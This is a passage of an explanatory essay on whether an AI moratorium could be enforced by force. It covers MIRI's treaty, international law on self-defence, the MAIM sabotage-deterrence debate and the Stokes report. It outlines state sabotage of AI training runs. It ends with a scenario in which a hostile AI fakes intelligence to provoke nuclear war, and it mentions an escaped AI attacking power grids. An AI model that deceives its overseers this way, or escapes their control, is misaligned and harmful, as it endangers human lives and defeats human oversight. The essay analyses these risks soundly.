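
MIRI also contrasts such alliances with NATO, which exists to deter an attack. It thinks some powerful people want superintelligence so badly that they can't be deterred, so the coalition would have to defeat their projects. Yet Scher and colleagues say they included the use of force openly in the agreement because deterrence is central to making it work. If both claims are right, the threat would stop most governments, but the members should still expect to attack the most determined holdouts.

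MIRI's other reply is that, without a treaty, some governments might attack a rival's project if they believed it could kill everyone. A treaty would at least give them inspections, a way to settle disputes, an orderly way to leave, and sanctions to try before using force. MIRI therefore sees the treaty as a way to avert war.

This argument is convincing for members, because a Chinese government that can send inspectors to an American site has less reason to bomb it. With a country outside the treaty, written rules could either lower or raise the risk of war. A ban on overthrowing governments might reassure the holdout's leaders, though they couldn't enforce it. But the same rules would give a cautious president a recognised procedure for attacking, and perhaps the confidence to use it. Which effect is larger depends on how willing governments would be to attack without a treaty, and there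 has never been a moratorium that could provide evidence.

### What the UN Charter permits

Almost every country belongs to the United Nations, and Article 2(4) of its Charter forbids members "the threat or use of force" against other states. Carayannis and Draper, in a paper on superintelligence and war, note that the Charter allows self-defence and military measures that the Security Council endorses. Lawyers add an exception for force used with the consent of the state concerned.

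The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, so it also affects the open warnings that Yudkowsky wants. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. Treaty members could therefore break the Charter by issuing such warnings, even if they never attacked.

MIRI relies on self-defence. Article XII of its proposed treaty cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act shortly before an attack begins. The usual test for this dates from 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant,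 overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A half-built data centre plainly fails that test, since the members still have months to talk, impose sanctions or attempt sabotage. The last hours of a dangerous training run come closer to meeting it, but the test concerns an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. The law of self-defence requires an attack to be imminent, whereas Article XII requires only that forbidden development be imminent, which could be months or years before any attack.

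According to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, the prevailing view is that anticipatory self-defence against an armed attack is the only legal basis for a pre-emptive strike. Some lawyers would interpret the requirement that the attack be imminent more loosely. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states facing attacks by armed groups should also consider how much harm an attack would do and whether they would get another chance to stop it. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts that when an American government lawyer defended a similar approach in 2016, Jack Goldsmith called it virtually equivalent to President George W. Bush's doctrine of pre-emption, while Bethlehem insisted the two were very different.

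A looser test would help the moratorium's members more than almost anyone, because if they are right about superintelligence, the harm would be total and they would get no second chance. They would still have to identify an armed attack. An AI that had already escaped and was crippling other countries' power grids might count as one. Several governments claim a right to strike armed groups in countries that are unwilling or unable to stop them, and they might extend that disputed claim to an escaped AI. But on MIRI's account, it would be too late by then to stop a superintelligence.

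Stretching self-defence to cover distant dangers also causes problems outside AI. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, points out that Russia cited self-defence against hypothetical dangers when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments disagree sharply about which dangers are real, and any of them could invoke an exception for sincere fear. Even the old test can be applied loosely. The Lawfare Project (2025), an advocacy group, held that Israel's strikes on Iran that year had met and exceeded it.

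The Security Council offers a much better legal route. It can authorise force against any "threat to the peace", even without an armed attack, and its binding decisions apply to all UN members, including those outside the moratorium. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, all of which have nuclear weapons. Any of them could block a strike on itself. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no veto, so the Council could in principle authorise a strike on one of them if no permanent member vetoed it.

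As a precedent for acting against a country that has left a treaty, Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, when it had already withdrawn from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions were binding because of the UN Charter, and the resolution did not authorise force, so the example supports a narrower rule than Article XII.

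An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), stays closer to the UN Charter. It proposes the same limit of 10^24 FLOP. Members would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council and settle disputes among themselves peacefully. No article authorises an attack, which avoids most of the legal problems, but a holdout with a veto on the Council could block any forceful response.

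### Whether members can bind an outsider

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Article XII of the proposed treaty nevertheless describes non-members as acting "in violation of" its rules. The members can't make an attack on a non-member lawful by agreeing among themselves that it is, because the UN Charter overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it.

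A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a forum thread about the TIME article, made the related objection that the only treaties they could think of that allow force against a non-signatory, such as NATO's, do so only after it has attacked a member. If that is right, Article XII would be a new kind of provision, and MIRI's examples of past bombing raids would show that states sometimes attack, but not that the law allows it.

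Members, by contrast, would have signed Article XII, so an attack on a member's data centre might count as force used with consent. Lawyers dispute whether a government can give irrevocable consent years in advance. A country that had joined and later left would have agreed that Protective Actions could continue after its departure, but it might argue that no country can sign away the Charter's protection.

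The Vienna Convention also limits how the members could get a holdout to sign. It makes a treaty void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat of force. If a threat to bomb the data centre breaks the Charter, a signature obtained that way has no legal value. Sanctions and trade restrictions don't fall under that rule, which is a legal reason for MIRI to put them first.

### What lawyers have concluded about AI

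Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, have addressed the question most directly. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), they ask whether the United States could lawfully disrupt Chinese AI development. They conclude that this development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. They were considering AI as a source of national power, not as an extinction risk. The greater harm from extinction would strengthen the case for force, but it wouldn't make research an armed attack.

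Other legal work on AI and force often addresses different questions. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) deals with intention and causation. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard argue that AI systems could lawfully authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent. Their argument would loosen the imminence requirement in MIRI's favour, but they call their position controversial, and the threat they have in mind is still a use of force.

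*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that existing law, including human rights law, already obliges states to regulate AI and cooperate against the threat it poses. If so, treaty members could accuse a reckless state that never signed of breaking rules it had already accepted. They could take it to a human rights tribunal that has jurisdiction, or respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state obey the law. Countermeasures may not include force, so this argument supports the early steps of Article XII but not an airstrike.

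An attack with a lawful purpose would also have to obey the laws of war, which allow attacks only on military objectives. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that a commercial data centre supporting military AI may qualify in some circumstances. An attack on a company site with no military customers would be much harder to justify, however dangerous the model being trained there. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that data centre staff are in principle protected as civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities.

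The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and harm to people elsewhere counts too. When a data centre in Strasbourg caught fire in 2021, more than 3.6 million web pages went offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Article XII's exception for "mission requirements" could not override the rule against excessive harm.

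Hacking is easier to defend legally than bombing. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting the data used to train an AI would probably not count as force, so the attacker wouldn't need to claim self-defence. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced the other state on matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Governments also disagree about whether a foreign cyber intrusion by itself violates sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026) writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that a strict rule would protect a government's own systems but limit what it could do to other countries' systems. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed sabotage could slow China's progress without breaking international law, and the United States could attempt it without a treaty.

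## The case for sabotage between rival states without a treaty

Corn and Jensen were considering secret American sabotage of Chinese AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think China would do the same to the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their March 2025 paper, makes the case for deterrence by threatened sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They named MAIM after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

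### Why a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state

A government that learns its rival is close to superintelligence has two things to fear. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and have AI scientists and engineers better than any human ones working for it nonstop. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that such a state could soon have missile defences and cyberweapons good enough to make other countries' nuclear weapons useless. The state could promise to use these new capabilities only for peaceful purposes, but they doubt that Russia, for example, would believe such a promise from the United States.

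Even a short lead could be decisive if AI systems designed their successors with no human researchers involved, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". Sam Altman has talked about doing a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of research at the old pace.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure that the leader would dominate everyone else. AI might keep improving gradually, with China a few months behind, or China might steal the leading American model. Nuclear powers could also protect their weapons well enough to still be able to retaliate. In any of these cases, China could accept coming second and would have much less reason to risk a war.

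Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no government can base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about recursion. This argument is more persuasive now than in 2025, because Amodei says AI systems at Anthropic are doing more and more to develop their successors. But faster research may not produce a decisive lead if rivals speed up too.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a threatened state to start with espionage. It might then blackmail an employee into tampering with the training data, or have hackers secretly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If secret methods failed, it could openly use cyberweapons against the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. The next step would be missile strikes on the data centre itself, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think these would probably be unnecessary. In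 the worst case, the state might threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to attack at every stage. Most companies have poor security, their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, the attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. But Iran was responding to an American military operation, so the attacks are poor evidence of what would happen if one country bombed another's data centre in peacetime.

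*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that states keep sabotage from turning into war by explaining their escalation ladders to one another, meaning the steps they would take and in what order. A government that knew a cyberattack on a cooling system was meant as a limited warning would be less likely to mistake it for the start of an invasion. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals inspect what the chips are doing. AI could carry out some of the inspections, which might reassure the rival without giving away trade secrets.

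States would also have to leave their own AI projects somewhat exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against fortifying them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If China saw the United States moving a data centre into a mountain, for instance, it might attack before the work was finished.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang never make clear whether they are predicting MAIM or recommending it. An anonymous commenter below their article replies that the three are doing both. According to the commenter, states can already sabotage each other's projects and have good reason to, and they should work to keep it that way as technology changes. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the case for general readers, presents MAIM as the likely default.

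A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the paper, suspected that calling MAIM inevitable was a way of making it happen. The reader also praised the paper for openly including missile strikes, which others had left unsaid.

### How MAIM differs from a moratorium

Yudkowsky's plan depends on governments believing that superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas the plan from Hendrycks and his co-authors requires only that they care about their own survival. A Chinese general who dismissed the risk of human extinction could still want to sabotage an American project that would leave China defenceless. Sabotage also requires no treaty. Spy agencies and cyber commands already prepare attacks on rivals' technology, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, and need little encouragement to target data centres too.

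But MAIM would also offer less protection against extinction. If the United States and China advanced at the same pace and could see what each other was doing, neither would have much reason to attack, and they might reach superintelligence together. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because the threat of sabotage could push states towards slower and less dangerous methods. That would help if the main danger came from rushing. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone no matter who built it, a slower race would only delay extinction.

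The two proposals also differ on stealing a rival's model. In the unsigned comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, theft counts as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the countries. That makes sense if the goal is to preserve a balance of power, but for someone who fears the model itself, theft would put a second dangerous copy in the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable system. They think the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept inspections, and would later help enforce any agreement they reached. MAIM would then start to resemble MIRI's Article XII, except that the members might have agreed to slow down rather than stop.

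### Whether rivals could see enough

A state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance only if it notices the bid in time. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that spies would concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres because these are relatively easy to see. A better algorithm could matter just as much but would not show up in satellite images. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model developed with far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

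Arnold fears that American analysts could misjudge China's progress in either direction. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, which could start an unnecessary conflict. Or they might miss a new design that put China ahead, which could leave the United States at China's mercy.

Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms if few AI projects were real bids for dominance. Suppose only one of 20 large projects is such a bid, and analysts recognise a real bid 90 percent of the time and mistake a harmless project for one 10 percent of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be wrong. A government might accept that error rate when deciding whether to hack a data centre, but it would be unlikely to accept it when deciding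 whether to bomb one.

Several things would make the analysts' job harder. Research takes place at many companies and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Arnold also expects China to be harder to spy on than the United States, because its government has fewer limits on domestic surveillance and closer ties to its leading AI companies. Either country might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is. And a spy who can see enough to judge a rival's progress may also be able to steal the research, so the rival has good reason to keep spies out even if it has nothing to hide.

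Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Frightened governments with bad information might attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. Inspections and regular talks would at least give them better information. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe early research on verification as promising.

This is a good argument for inspections but a less convincing defence of the whole scheme, because a government that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hiding and fortifying a project would be expensive and slow it down. That might discourage a company short of money, but a government that thought it was close to permanent dominance would probably accept the expense and delay.

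### Where to draw the line

In nuclear deterrence, incoming missiles are an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. AI improves in small steps, though, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should prompt an attack. If American models get slightly better every month, China may never see a single improvement that seems worth a war, even though the total change over a few years is enormous.

MAIM proposes intelligence recursion as the line a rival must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the US power grid. Governments could start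 with a rough line and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage could show the rival that it had gone too far.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison. China has little to gain from blacking out American cities in peacetime, so it may have held back for reasons unrelated to vague threats. Superintelligence, by contrast, would offer a huge reward for going slightly further than the rival expected. Recursion may also arrive gradually. A company could leave 95 percent of its research to AI and have people approve the rest, and its government could still truthfully say that the research was not fully autonomous.

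David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's treaty, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years. If a recursion could be faster than that, they would draw the line earlier to leave a wider safety margin, and enforce it with inspections. An earlier line, however, would cover more ordinary AI research and bring MAIM closer to a moratorium.

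### Whether sabotage would cost a rival enough

Three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, made a more basic objection within days of the paper's release. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival sabotage it. Ignoring the threat would at least give the state a chance of keeping its programme.

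Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, which leaves it far worse off than if it had not started one. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a country that races to build advanced AI mainly risks having its project set back by sabotage, so it has much less to lose by trying.

The damage might also be temporary. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild a bombed data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Some of their comparisons with MAD are less useful. For example, they worry that a state might not know whom to blame for an attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, since an attack can ruin a training run even if nobody knows who did it.

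Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND objection that even a determined rival would have to spend money and time protecting itself, which would leave less for research. The rival might also choose safer methods if other states threatened to attack only the most dangerous ones. If it continued despite several rounds of sabotage and refused to negotiate, its intentions would be clear, and other states could justifiably consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They do not think any state would keep racing against a response that strong.

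Much of the argument depends on what "sober next steps" means. If it means war, MAIM does have a punishment far worse than losing an AI programme, but it also carries the danger it is meant to avoid. If it means more sabotage, the attacks could go on for years, and the risks would add up. If each attack delayed the rival by six months and had a 5 percent chance of starting a war, delaying the rival by three years would take six attacks, and the chance that at least one of them started a war would be about 26 percent.

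### Whether the threat could provoke an attack

The threatened state can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than attacking an American data centre. One of the three RAND researchers returned to this weakness in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argued that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

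Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and conceal how far its AI had advanced. They admit that this would be risky, but don't think it obviously worse than MAIM without clear red lines and agreed escalation ladders. It would also keep open the possibility of an American victory, which MAIM would give up.

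Arnold is more worried that the threat would be believed. If American leaders thought China was about to sabotage their best project, they might attack Chinese AI first. Chinese leaders could foresee this and try to attack before the Americans did. This could happen even if neither government wanted a war, as long as both thought waiting was more dangerous than attacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race, not MAIM, for this pressure. They expect governments to attack early and on bad information if there are no agreed limits on sabotage. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the real coercion was one state's attempt to dominate all the others.

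That answer depends on both countries agreeing on what counts as an attempt to dominate. An American company might say it was building AI to cure diseases, while China saw the same data centre as a bid for world power. Each side would then consider itself the defender. International law doesn't settle the dispute in favour of MAIM, because training a model is not an armed attack.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* shows how two countries could end up sabotaging each other even though both would prefer that neither did. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country gains a point by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with 2 points instead of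 3.

This supports the prediction that rivals will want to sabotage each other's AI. But in the model they carry out the sabotage, whereas under MAIM the threat is usually meant to be enough. In real life the two countries would face the same choice repeatedly, which can make restraint the better choice. The RAND paper also studies repeated games, sudden new weapons and pre-emptive strikes.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), the latter of whom also worked on the RAND reply to MAIM, prefer to make the United States better able to survive trouble. Their model is the Cold War, when submarines and protected missiles meant that neither superpower had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. They want to make American AI similarly resilient without slowing it down. That would reduce the temptation to attack first,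 but it would also remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends and do nothing to stop superintelligence.

### The Stokes report and the headlines about it

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to the defence establishment, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on what would happen if the United States or China developed artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama White House. He assumes that this development is close or has already happened, rather than predicting when it will, and asks what governments should do.

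Two of his nine recommendations resemble MAIM. He wants the US government to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. He also recommends talks with China about AGI and better ways of tracking progress towards it, which would help with Arnold's problem.

Stokes discusses attacks as options for a country that has fallen behind. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His final option is missiles and bombs, which he describes as the most dangerous and most likely to lead to escalation.

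At an online event in early September, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He thought going through the details would help officials work backwards from the technology to policy, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons. Futurism quotes his warning that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries.

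Stokes wants the government to find out whether, when and how it might use force, but does not tell it to bomb China, so TechRadar's headline goes too far. Still, choosing targets and deciding what evidence would justify an attack would bring officials closer to one. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

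*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also cited CNAS's connections with the US government as a reason to fear that the idea would become policy.

Stokes himself gives a reason for caution. He writes that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. If he is right, the United States could probably wait to see what China did with AGI. The results of his proposed exercise may depend heavily on whether the participants agree with him about this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in similar exercises at RAND, people who expected AGI to give the first country to build it an advantage favoured a more aggressive response,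 which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

Stokes's version is also less mutual than MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have both countries accept that their own projects could be attacked, whereas Stokes advises the United States on how to stop China while continuing its own AI development. A Chinese strategist could use the same reasoning to justify attacking American data centres, and the United States has more frontier data centres than China.

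### Whether to say it aloud

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI also want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools, but for a deal with China. Jeremie told Shapira in October 2026 that a treaty was a "non-starter" because ratifying it would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The brothers had just published an analysis based on interviews with leading arms control negotiators, who also doubted that there would be a treaty.

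Jeremie described one disaster that could bring about a deal, an AI incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. The United States would then have to verify that China had really stopped, and he said the technology to do this with confidence doesn't exist yet. Developing it after the disaster might take too long.

Jeremie disagrees with Yudkowsky and would rather not talk about bombing. In Yudkowsky's example of a Russian data centre, such silence causes the war, because Russia's leaders think an airstrike is unlikely until the bombs fall. Hendrycks and Khoja take a middle position. They would have a state tell its rivals which steps it might take and what kinds of project worry it, but might leave the exact trigger vague.

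The response to Stokes gives Harris some support. The think tank report mostly asked officials to study the question, but Global Times still wrote that American containment of China had slipped into "fantasies of force". An official threat would have caused far more anger and could also have strengthened the people in Beijing who wanted to move Chinese AI somewhere bombs couldn't reach.

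## The case against enforcing a pause by force

Some opponents of bombing data centres want a worldwide pause on advanced AI but think that threatening war would wreck the pause or kill more people than it saved. Others oppose the pause as well, because they find the extinction forecast too speculative or fear the surveillance a ban would need.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) has published a plan for a pause. Every UN member would sign a treaty against training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 until its makers could guarantee its safety. A new agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs. The plan has no provision for military force or for a nuclear power that refuses to sign.

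### Whether a nuclear power would obey

In 2023 a critic of Yudkowsky's TIME article imagined China making the threat instead. In this scenario, Xi Jinping announces that AI is about to endanger humanity and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research. If it refuses, China will bomb the data centres of Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at less than 1 percent.

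American leaders would suspect a bluff. They would also worry that if they gave in, China would make another demand and other countries would copy China, so that obeying might lead to more confrontations than refusing. They might speed up AI research, taking less care over safety, in the hope of finding a defence against nuclear missiles, and they might move data centres to places bombs can't reach. After six months China would have to back down or attack, and by then the world would be closer to nuclear war without being any safer from AI.

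This argument is persuasive when a single rival makes a sudden demand. But Xi offers nothing in return in this example, whereas the members of a moratorium would have stopped their own projects first. They could also announce the rule before the holdout had built anything, as Yudkowsky recommends.

Nuclear powers have occasionally given in to threats. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba under threat of an American attack. In return, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev was also giving up a base abroad rather than a project at home. The case suggests that a threat can work when it comes with a concession, but it offers little support for an ultimatum without one.

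The critic expected supporters to point to the treaty, and answered that a nuclear power that had not joined would still face an ultimatum. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any government that understood superintelligence would want to join, because its leaders don't want to die either. They suspect that people who worry about defectors are imagining leaders who expect a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might take that gamble, but doubt that its leader would want to defy a coalition of, say, the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain, all plainly in fear for their lives.

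Few governments could defy that coalition, but if the holdout were the United States or China, the coalition would lack one of its two strongest members. After Stokes discussed strikes as an option, Global Times declared that China would "not let this fantasy succeed". An editorial doesn't commit the Chinese government, but this one shows how humiliating yielding in public would be. Leaders who share the fear of AI hardly need the threat of force, and leaders who see AI as their route to world power are the most likely to resist it. The threat would do most to change the minds of leaders who doubt that AI is deadly but don't expect to gain much from it.

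### Deaths caused by enforcement

In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar objects that Yudkowsky is willing to actually doom humanity to avoid a doom that is still theoretical. Bombing a data centre would kill the people working there, and if the holdout country retaliated, its missiles might kill millions more within hours.

The attack would save humanity only if four uncertain things were all true: the project was on course to build a superintelligence, that superintelligence would be deadly, the bombs would stop the project, and nobody else would build one before engineers learned to make it safe. If each had an even chance, independently of the others, the attack would have a 1 in 16 chance of preventing extinction. Those odds are invented, and Yudkowsky would say that a superintelligence is almost certain to be deadly.

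Even someone who shares his fear has reason to doubt the last two conditions. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a model to estimate that extensive attacks on a country's AI chips would cause a delay of roughly one to five years, and a government could recover much of the lost time by nationalising the chips that survived. One round of bombing wouldn't delay AI for the 30 years or more that Yudkowsky thinks safety research may need, and each further round would risk war again.

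In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues against private violence on the grounds that killing puppies doesn't cure a child's cancer, however desperate the parent is. The same reasoning applies to governments, because the size of the danger is a reason to look for something that works but isn't evidence that an airstrike would.

Supporters of enforcement can fairly answer that nuclear retaliation is a forecast too, since no country has ever started a nuclear war over a data centre. So critics can't treat deaths from retaliation as certain and deaths from superintelligence as hypothetical. The evidence for the nuclear danger is still stronger. Nuclear weapons exist, they destroyed two cities in 1945, and armed forces have plans for using them, while nobody has built a superintelligence. But if Yudkowsky is right, governments that wait for equally good evidence about superintelligence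 will get it too late to act.

### What a frightened world could do instead

The 2023 critic also thought that a world alarmed enough to fight over AI would have better options. Governments could spend trillions on safety research and put the best people in every field to work on it. They could cut off a country that refused the ban from chips, trade and the internet. If the research made extinction less likely, there would be less reason to risk a war. The critic accepted that risking one might make sense to someone who, like Yudkowsky, thought doom almost certain otherwise.

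This is a good argument against bombing early, but a weaker one against bombing as a last resort, because research in the member countries wouldn't slow down a holdout that was racing ahead. Whether the members would ever be left with only that option depends on how much they could achieve by peaceful means.

Controls on chips look the most promising. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China tell chipmakers to supply only licensed customers, and the two governments send auditors to check. The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. MIRI would also restrict expertise, because there are few leading researchers and a country outside the ban could gain a lot by hiring some of them. Member countries would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist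 banned research anywhere, and could arrest those who did. They would also pay former AI developers to work on safer subjects, so that a country outside the ban would have to outbid them.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Parties to the CFC treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join without anyone having to threaten force. But the ozone layer could survive some cheating, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

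Inspections need the host country's consent, and even willing governments find them hard to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The treaty signed that year left underground tests legal.

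Daley expects the same trouble with AI, because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival would also expose secrets. He considers a more modest deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but would not have to limit or stop them. The deal would reduce surprises, but a country that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to agree.

Offering a holdout a share of AI's benefits leads to a dispute over power. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that China would want access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which the United States would probably refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

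Peaceful measures could therefore delay a holdout with few chips, perhaps for many years, but they might not stop it. MIRI presents North Korea as a good example of how to treat a country that defies the rules, yet it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The measures would do much less against the United States or China, which already have the chips and engineers.

Anyone who rules out force must accept that a determined nuclear power may build superintelligence. They can defend that choice by arguing that the AI might be controllable, that talks might resume, or that war would be worse. Supporters of enforcement are right that ruling out force is dangerous. But they also have to show that an attack would improve humanity's chances, which doesn't follow from the failure of all other measures.

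### Bombing a country that never agreed

The 2023 critic thought it would be morally wrong for foreign governments to bomb a poor country for refusing their order to stop building an AI, even if they offered compensation. Uganda, for example, might be building one to find a cure for a disease that afflicts its people, and might have signed no treaty with those governments.

MIRI's proposed limits are low enough that a small project in a country such as Uganda could break them. At 2025 prices, 500 H100 chips would cost about $16 million, and a training run on them could exceed the proposed limit in under two months. Under the September draft, states that attacked Uganda could presume that the project was aimed at superintelligence.

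Supporters would reply that Uganda could do its research on the coalition's computers. PauseAI would also still allow narrow systems, such as programs that recognise cancer in images. If members kept those promises, Uganda would lose little by complying, and the objection would be much weaker. But its doctors would still depend on the goodwill of foreign governments, and the technicians killed in a raid would have threatened nobody. Because Uganda has no nuclear weapons, members might also find it much easier to bomb Uganda than a nuclear power running a far more dangerous project.

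### False evidence from a hostile AI

An AI that already wanted to wipe out humanity might exploit the enforcement policy. In the 2023 critic's scenario, governments are cutting off the computing power the AI needs, and a nuclear war would kill most of the people in its way, provided it could keep running somewhere. If the great powers have promised to bomb hidden data centres, the AI could provoke that war by tricking them into believing Russia has one, much as false intelligence persuaded people that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

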